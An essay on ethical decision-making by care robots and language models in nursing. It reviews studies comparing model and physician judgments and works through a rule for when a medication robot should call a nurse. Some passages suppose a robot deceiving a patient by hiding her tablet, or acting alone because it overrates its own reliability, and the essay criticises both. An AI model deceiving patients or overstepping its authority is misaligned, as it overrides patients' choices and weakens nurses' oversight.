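A closer comparison gives models and clinicians the same cases. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 short yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain and refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife called. He is distressed but knows who and where he is. Should the crew take him to hospital? Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered all the cases, and the majority answer became the standard. Three models, all now old, also answered them.

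GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority in 27 of the 44 cases, Llama 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22. Gemini's score may sound half right, but on yes-or-no questions it is no better than chance. To allow for this, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept giving the same overall number of yeses and noes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two ethicists consider 100 refusals and say whether staff may override each one:

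| | Ethicist B: override | Ethicist B: accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist A: override | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Ethicist A: accept | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 84 cases, so pₒ is 0.84. Each of them accepts 90 per cent of refusals, so they would often agree by chance. Both would override in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and both would accept in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes pₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. They agree on most cases but hardly at all about which patients' refusals to override. If each had instead overridden half of the refusals and they had still agreed on 84 cases, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68.

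In the experiment by Mugu and colleagues, each model's agreement with the physicians' majority, measured by kappa, was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for Llama and 0 for Gemini. The physicians agreed well with one another, and so did the models. Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two judges, was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models. The models mostly made the same mistakes, so a hospital that asked a second model to check the first would have caught few of them.

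In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini wrongly answered that the surgeon could go ahead because it was in the girl's interest, and overlooked the need for her parents' consent. The team then had ChatGPT rewrite the question. Gemini answered the new version correctly, but that version mentioned the consent Gemini had missed, in the phrase "the necessary consent and authority".

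With changes like this, the models eventually matched the physicians in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases, and kappa rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. These figures don't show how the models would do on new cases, because the team had kept adjusting the prompts on the same 44 until the number of differences stopped falling. The adjustments also depended on knowing the physicians' answers, which a nurse asking about a new case wouldn't have.

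### Cases that divide physicians

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for cases without an agreed answer. A language model drafted dilemmas based on cases from the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Each of the remaining 50 offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different principles of medical ethics, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him go home. Twenty-five American physicians chose one recommendation in each case, and 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each case ten times.

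Agreement among the physicians was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same recommendation. The models' answers, by contrast, rarely changed when a case was repeated. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer nearly every time on at least half of the cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. The models often mentioned values on both sides, but this did not make their answers less consistent.

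These figures don't show that the models are more dogmatic than doctors. The physicians' figure measures disagreement between 25 people who each answered once, while each model's figure measures how often one model's answers differ when it is asked repeatedly. A single physician might also answer consistently, as most people did in the repeated kidney surveys. The difference still matters because patients who all ask the same model get one judgment instead of the range they would get from 25 physicians. Chandak and colleagues write that a single model that nobody checks would amplify its own values across all those patients.

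They estimated those values from the choices as a weight for each principle, with the same kind of formula that other researchers used for the features of kidney patients. A recommendation scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each principle, the formula multiplies the difference between the two recommendations' scores by the principle's weight. The sum of the results is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first recommendation over the second. Suppose that accepting a refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and overriding it does the reverse. A judge with weights of 1.0 for autonomy and 0.6 for beneficence would get 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, which means a 69 per cent chance of accepting the refusal.

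As a group, the physicians gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or non-maleficence. The models differed considerably from one another, but most were no further from the average physician than some physicians were. This is mildly reassuring, although the weights depend on disputed labels. When eight other physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on average only 59 per cent of the time about whether a recommendation promoted a principle, violated it or did neither.

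The design also leaves out responses a good nurse would often choose. Chandak and colleagues wanted choices they could compare, so they wrote cases with no obvious third option and little chance to delay. In the tablet case, asking the woman why she is refusing is probably better than giving in to her daughter or walking away.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared models only with each other. They gave five models 60 short dilemmas, with a median length of 18 words, and asked whether to approve a proposed action. Agreement between the models, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.55. The models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered, but in 12 of these the only disagreement was a "no" from Llama 3 8B, a small model. It approved 17 per cent of the actions, while the other four approved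 39 to 44 per cent. This may be another example of small models' tendency to answer "no".

Models that agreed on a verdict also sometimes disagreed about the reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which every model had said "no" and found that the main justifications differed materially in two. The models have the same moral performance on those two cases, but they might well reach different verdicts if one of the facts changed.

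### When the experts disagree

When physicians disagree, no model can agree with all of them. In a typical case from Chandak and colleagues' set, the disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. A model that chose the majority answer would agree with a randomly chosen physician 72 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible, while two physicians chosen at random would agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time. A model could therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other just by always choosing the most popular answer. That would not make it wiser than they are, and in some cases the minority may be right.

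There is also no single figure for how much clinicians agree about ethics. Kappa was 0.77 in Mugu and colleagues' study and 0.244 in Chandak and colleagues' study. The difference seems to be mostly because the first group chose cases on which physicians agree and the second chose cases on which they don't. Anyone who reports that a model "matches the experts" should therefore also report how well the experts matched each other on the same cases.

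Both panels consisted of physicians, who may have no special training in ethics. Few figures seem to have been published on how often clinical ethicists agree with one another, and there is no reason to expect perfect agreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that medical ethicists disagree about general principles and whole frameworks as well as about cases, and that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Ethicists have occasionally marked models' answers. In 2024 Michael Balas and colleagues had six ethicists assess GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and found its reasoning limited when a case required nuance. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient, and its researchers have begun working with hospital ethics committees to find out whether the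 committees would agree.

A written standard avoids some of this, since a model either complies with it or does not. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on 986 questions based on Chinese regulations about reproductive medicine. It concluded that they were too unreliable and unsafe to counsel patients on their own. All of them were poor at citing the rules they relied on and at expressing empathy. But a model might fail such a test because it reasoned badly, or because it had learned the standards of another country. The researchers could distinguish these causes by putting the regulations in the prompt. Models that had lacked only the rules would then answer correctly, so any remaining failures would have another cause, such as bad reasoning.

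A hospital can test its robot without settling every moral disagreement. It could give the tablet case to a panel of nurses, patients and ethicists and ask which answers would be unacceptable, rather than which is best. The panel might divide over whether the robot should come back in an hour or fetch a nurse, and the test should then accept either. If nearly everyone rejected telling the woman that her tablet was a vitamin, a robot that told her so should fail, however thoughtful its explanation.

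## When a robot should act, advise or hand over

A robot that passes every test a hospital gives it may still not be the one that should decide whether the woman takes her heart tablet. A student nurse might also judge the case correctly, but ward staff would still expect her to ask someone before acting. A robot hands over when it passes a decision to a responsible person instead of acting on its own verdict. To do this at the right times, it must determine whether the decision is its to make and estimate how likely its verdict is to be wrong.

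### From verdict to act

The robot should first check who has authority, because that alone can settle whether it should act, advise or hand over. The decision belongs to the woman if she has capacity, and otherwise to the person who decides for her. The robot has only the authority the hospital gives it.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of mostly separate replies, suggests ways to limit that authority. Adam Poulsen would give care robots "limited moral freedom". They would make ethical decisions only in situations their designers had chosen beforehand, and safety would always come first. In his example, a self-driving wheelchair lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if she is about to hit something. Susan and Michael Anderson, two of his co-authors, would keep people in charge where there is no agreement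 about the ethics.

A hospital might let a ward robot offer a tablet twice, explain a change in its colour and record a refusal, but have staff decide whether to press, deceive or force a patient. The robot then doesn't have to weigh the daughter's request about the yoghurt. It refuses and tells a nurse what she asked.

Within its limits, the robot still has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about the facts or the ethics. A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide. The model's record on similar cases that nurses have checked is a better guide, and so is whether it gives the same verdict when someone rewords the question.

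The robot should also give the woman reasons she can dispute. If it says, "You said no, so I'm leaving the tablet. It's the second you've missed, so I'm telling the nurse," she can reply that she took yesterday's at her daughter's house. "My assessment favours your autonomy" would give her nothing to correct. Her reply must also be able to change what the robot does next.

### A rule for calling someone

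Suppose the hospital has authorised the robot to accept refusals. Let p be the chance that its verdict is wrong, H the harm if it acts on a wrong verdict, and C the cost of calling someone, which includes the interruption and any harm from the delay. The robot should hand over if:

p × H > C

The numbers below are invented. One unit is the harm done by taking a nurse away from other patients for a few minutes. The robot's verdict is "accept the refusal" on both evenings.

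| | Harm if wrong (H) | Chance of error (p) | p × H | Cost of calling (C) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evening | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | Accepts the refusal |
| Third evening | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | Calls a nurse |

Calling does more harm on the third evening because a delay matters more by then. The robot may act alone if its chance of error is no higher than C divided by H, which is 20 per cent on the first evening and 2 per cent on the third.

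Waiting may be better than either. On the first evening, if another conversation in an hour would reduce the chance of error to 0.04 and the delay itself would do 0.1 units of harm, the expected harm of waiting would be 0.1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.3 units. Accepting the refusal at once has an expected harm of 0.5, so the robot should come back in an hour. On the third evening it should call straight away and leave the tablet in its cup until the nurse arrives.

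So far the rule assumes that the nurse is always right. If she is wrong with probability q, calling her is worthwhile only if:

(p − q) × H > C

With q at 0.04, the third evening gives 0.06 × 100 = 6, which is still more than 2. But if the nurse glances at the robot's verdict and agrees without talking to the woman, her chance of error becomes the same as the robot's, and the call achieves nothing. The robot should therefore tell the nurse what the woman said and how many doses she has missed, but withhold its verdict until the nurse has formed hers.

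If the robot were more accurate than the nurse, p − q would be negative and the robot would never call under the rule. That might be a reason for the hospital to give the robot more authority, but the robot should not draw that conclusion for itself.

The rule also depends on someone's moral judgment of how harmful it is to ignore a refusal compared with missing a dose. A hospital that counted only damage to the heart would get a robot that gave in to the daughter too easily. Nurses and patients should be able to see the numbers given to these harms and argue about them.

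### When the robot misjudges its own reliability

A robot that knows its average error rate exactly can still badly underestimate its chance of being wrong about a particular patient. Suppose it has judged 1,000 refusals. In 960 of them the patient was clear-headed, and the robot made one mistake. In the other 40 the patient's confusion came and went, and the robot made four. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, but for patients like this woman it is 10 per cent.

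If the robot uses the overall rate on the third evening, p × H is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so it accepts the refusal and calls nobody. The correct value of p × H is 10. Over 100 such evenings, acting alone would produce about ten wrong verdicts and 1,000 units of harm. Calling a nurse each time would account for 200 units, and her four mistakes would add 400, for a total of 600.

Using the error rate for similar patients would help, but the robot may not have seen enough of them. A robot with a true error rate of 2 per cent would get through 150 cases without a mistake about one time in 20. So the robot would need a perfect record on roughly 150 similar cases before anyone could be fairly sure that its error rate was below the limit for the third evening. Few wards will see 150 intermittently confused patients refuse a third consecutive dose, and someone would have to judge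 whether each of the robot's verdicts was right, so the robot should call until it has that record.

Too little confidence also causes trouble. If the robot put its chance of error at 0.30 on the first evening, p × H would be 1.5 and it would call a nurse about a single missed dose. On a ward with twenty refusals a night, nurses might start ignoring its calls, including the one on the third evening.

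Instead of relying on the robot's self-assessment, a hospital could require it to call a nurse after certain triggers, such as a second missed dose, new confusion or any request to deceive a patient. This is cruder than the rule and would waste some of the nurses' time. But missed doses are easy to count, and an overconfident robot would still call for help.

### How people judge robots that override a refusal

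A hospital might also want to know how patients and families would react. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran five experiments and a field study in which people read about a human or robot nurse who was told to medicate an unwilling patient by force, and who either did so or respected the refusal. People judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. They also held the human more responsible and found the human more trustworthy, whatever the nurse decided, and the decision made no difference to trust.

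Soares and colleagues adapted this story into eight versions, which they divided among 524 participants. In 2035, Lena, who is a nurse or a nursing robot depending on the version, is caring at home for a woman who is physically ill but has no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena argues from either the benefits of taking it or the harm of refusing it, then either respects the woman's decision or tells her that she will have to take it.

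The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with human and robot carers combined.

| Rating | Respected the refusal | Overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

The difference is by far the largest for warmth. The score of 4.54 is above the middle of the scale, so people mildly accepted even a carer who overruled a patient able to decide for herself. Overruling her made the carer seem more trustworthy only when Lena had argued from the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01).

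People held the human Lena more responsible than the robot, 4.44 against 3.30, and found her slightly warmer. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on acceptability, competence or trustworthiness. People rated only Lena, so the ratings don't show whom they would hold responsible instead of the robot.

Unlike Laakasuo's participants, these people were no harsher on a robot that overrode the refusal. This may be because Lena only insists, whereas the nurse in the earlier studies uses force. The samples also differed. Soares and colleagues recruited through social networks and acquaintances, and dropped 317 of their 841 volunteers for incomplete answers or failing a check that they had read the story properly. Only about one in nine of the rest had ever needed care at home.

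The carer could not fetch a colleague or hide the medicine in either team's stories, so the results bear only indirectly on the tablet case. Soares and colleagues conclude that a carer should reframe the dilemma by accepting that the patient does not want the medicine and trying to understand what she means by refusing it. Designers would learn more from an experiment that included this response than from another comparison of giving in to the patient with overruling her.

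### Opacity and borrowed authority

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, argue that a machine that only gives advice creates new problems, even if it might seem to avoid most of these because a person still decides. They object to the proposal to use programs such as METHAD in place of clinical ethicists, the specialists who advise hospital staff on hard cases.

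They describe a real case in which one of them was the ethicist. A 17-year-old boy, HIV positive since birth, was in hospital for something minor. Routine procedures wore him down, and he began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. He understood his illness well. The nurses feared for his health but hated the idea of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving medicine on a distressed patient, especially if one dose is enough. But this boy's drugs had to be taken twice a day indefinitely and could not help him in the long run without his cooperation. Afterwards the nurses could explain to his family and their colleagues what they were doing and why.

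A program might have given the same verdict and shown that it weighted autonomy above beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson think this explains nothing, like saying that one football team beat another because it scored more points. The staff need to know why autonomy outweighs beneficence here but not in the case of a single dose.

The tablet case is similar. The mother takes a tablet every evening, so hiding it in yoghurt would have to work every night, though her daughter talks as if doing it once would solve the problem. If the mother found a tablet, she might give up yoghurt as well as her medicine.

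Byrnes and Robinson argue that a language model could not supply the missing explanation, because it would only invent a justification for another program's answer. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give his patient, which may be good but played no part in his recommendation.

This objection is stronger against a robot that acts than against one that advises. The patient has to take the obstetrician's word that the reasons apply to her, but a nurse who is told that forced treatment would have to continue twice a day for years can check this herself, and the argument is good whatever produced it. If the robot acts, though, people need to know what really drives its verdicts, because that determines what it will do with the next patient.

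Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about the program's authority. If staff may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in consulting it. If they must obey it, nothing protects patients from its mistakes, which may result from something as simple as a typing error in the data. An ethicist could check each recommendation, but then the hospital would still have to pay the ethicist, and saving that salary was the program's main attraction.

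Clinicians could be required to consider a robot's advice without having to follow it. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors have freedom to decide because it serves their patients, not for its own sake. A doctor has no right to ignore an AI tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions, but she may, and sometimes must, depart from its advice if she has arguments that it is wrong for this patient. To do so, she needs enough information about the tool, the skill to fit its output into her own decision, and working conditions that leave her free to disagree. A nurse could likewise have to consider the robot's view and write down why she rejected it, so that unexpected advice would have some effect.

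Byrnes and Robinson argue that, although staff may ignore human ethicists too, an ethicist gives reasons, which staff feel some pressure to address, and learns things about the case in conversation that no form would capture. This is a fair criticism of METHAD because its questions are fixed. It applies less to current language models, since a nurse can tell one that the boy was exhausted and ask whether that matters. But she has to know that his exhaustion is worth mentioning, while an ethicist who visits the ward can see it for herself.

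### Losing skill and losing track of responsibility

People who hand their moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, add that on Aristotle's view people need to practise moral judgment to live well, so they would lose something even if the machines judged better.

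Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, take seriously the danger that people will lose moral skill, particularly in care work. But they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers just to let people keep making worse decisions. They argue that people would still exercise their judgment with friends and family, in choosing how to live, and even in video games. That may keep a nurse a decent person, but it won't teach her to tell whether a patient is refusing out of fear or after careful thought, which nurses learn by working with patients.

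The hand-over rule could make nurses worse at handling hard refusals, because they would get less practice if the robot dealt with every easy one. In the third-evening example, if the nurse's chance of error rose from 0.04 to 0.09, calling her would prevent only 1 unit of harm and cause 2. Under the rule, the robot would then stop calling her. To keep nurses in practice, a hospital could leave them some of the ordinary refusals, even if the robot could manage them. It is unclear how quickly such skills fade, because the arguments on both sides are predictions, not measurements.

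Herzog describes a different danger, in which a chief executive has assistants that copy her moral views and apply them throughout her company. Human managers have their own projects and consciences and sometimes resist, but these "moral replicas" never would. In a hospital, a manager could set every robot to press patients a little harder to agree, because refusals take up time. Some nurses would object to that instruction, and a few would quietly disobey.

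Formosa and Ryan distinguish several problems of responsibility. People may blame a robot when they should blame its makers. Nobody may be fully to blame if the robot made a choice that its makers and owners did not control. It is also unclear what punishing a robot would mean. They think law and convention can fill these gaps, as when the law holds a dog's owner responsible for a bite she didn't foresee. Owners could also pay into a compulsory insurance scheme. Money may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished, and Formosa and Ryan admit that their answers don't settle the whole debate.

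In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons blame the designers and builders. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* (Ulrich, Oh and colleagues, 2026) puts responsibility for using AI in a clinical setting on the clinician, in this case the nurse. Neither answer works for every mistake. If the robot accepts a third refusal and calls nobody, the nurse on duty could not have prevented the mistake, so holding her responsible would be unfair. If it calls her and she tells it over the intercom to carry on, she is at least partly responsible. The principle, as Byrnes and Robinson point out, is that responsibility depends partly on who had the authority to prevent the outcome. A log of what the robot reported, whom it called and what that person decided would settle many of these questions.

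### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would avoid these difficulties by not selling robots said to reason about ethics. They examine researchers' reasons for building artificial moral agents, meaning robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time, and find none convincing.

One argument for building machines that can reason about ethics is that they are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and well trained, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with life-and-death decisions, but a human operator makes them.

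Another argument for giving robots moral reasoning is that it would stop them from hurting people. Engineers already prevent harm from machines such as lawnmowers with guards, sensors and limits on where people may use them, without giving the machines moral reasoning. If a robot is too complicated to predict, engineers would restrict where it works. They also find it odd to promise the public a machine that is both unpredictable and trustworthy.

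They doubt that robots could reliably prevent misuse, because it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, it is unclear whether a robot should fetch an elderly man his fourth glass of wine. They also object to the hope that machines will be better moral reasoners than people, because nobody could confirm this without already knowing the moral truth. They conclude by calling for a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills, and say developers should make safe robots and describe them as safe.

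Poulsen and colleagues disagree with this for different reasons, and sometimes with each other. Poulsen thinks care robots will need some ethical judgment because there are too few human carers. The Andersons say that ethics requires more than avoiding harm, since a robot minding a child might rightly push him over to keep him out of the path of a car. Fabio Fossa argues that if a job takes moral judgment when a person does it, giving a machine the whole job also gives it a moral role, whether or not the designers wanted that. Corti is consistent with Fossa's argument because a person still does the operator's job.

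Alan Winfield, a roboticist, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable, and doubts it would be wise to use them in the real world. But in 2019 he thought a moratorium was premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed. If such robots became practical, he wanted public consultation first and stricter regulation than for other robots.

Formosa and Ryan discuss a patient who refuses medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to ensure she always took it, which would ignore her autonomy. They think a robot may need moral judgment when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must choose between two people's safety, or when safety conflicts with another value. They add that this applies only if passing the judgment to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

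That condition matters more than the rest of the argument. Their main example is a self-driving car about to crash, which has no time to consult anyone. On a ward, there is a nurse down the corridor, and on the third evening the robot should fetch her. The case for a robot with its own moral judgment is stronger in the home of someone who lives alone, where help may be hours away. Even there, phoning a nurse would often be enough.

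Fossa points out that machines that freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation would not really be autonomous and would be less attractive to buyers. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a robot that gives out medicines. A robot that leaves a refused tablet in its cup and calls someone freezes in this sense, but it is still useful to the many patients who want their tablets. Its designers still have to make a moral judgment, because they must choose how many missed doses should trigger the call. In Moor's terms, the robot would be an implicit ethical agent whose moral judgments its designers had made in advance.

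Giving a robot more moral judgment could also make patients trust it less. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a care robot that, for moral reasons, deceives a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine. The woman in the tablet case might prefer a robot that could not even consider hiding the tablet in yoghurt.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are therefore right about most of what a robot does on a staffed ward. But a blanket ban on sale would be hard to apply now, because companies sell general-purpose language models that anyone can ask for a moral verdict. It would make more sense to restrict what a hospital may let such a model do without asking a person.

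### Present use and what the law requires

Most AI in nursing does more routine work than deciding about refusals. In February 2026 Ulrich and colleagues listed its uses as predicting how patients will fare, interpreting scans, summarising records, drafting messages and, increasingly, recording and reporting conversations between patients and staff. Managers use AI to forecast staffing needs and detect fraud. Robots already serve as companions in some homes and help with daily tasks. None of the uses they listed lets a machine make the final decision when a patient refuses treatment.

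Even without making a moral judgment, these tools can still affect such decisions by leaving out facts that a good judgment depends on. Ulrich and colleagues ask what happens when an AI tool decides which of a patient's remarks are worth noting. If a summary of the woman's record omits her old request that nobody trick her, a tired nurse may agree to the yoghurt without knowing she had made that request.

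Ulrich and colleagues want record systems to state clearly when AI has written a summary or suggestion. They want nurses to help design the tools and keep monitoring them, and they would set limits on AI in end-of-life conversations. They warn that nurses who rely too heavily on the values built into a system may lose some of their own moral agency.

Under the International Code of Medical Ethics, which *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* cites, doctors are responsible for their individual medical decisions and must not change a sound judgment because of instructions that conflict with medical considerations. So a doctor could not excuse a bad decision by saying that the software had recommended it.

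The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not yet apply, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which could include a robot that dispenses medicines.

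A hospital might meet this kind of oversight requirement by training a nurse to supervise the robots and giving her the power to overrule them. She generally wouldn't have to approve each decision. Whether this protected the woman on the third evening would depend on how many robots the nurse was supervising and whether one of them called her in time.
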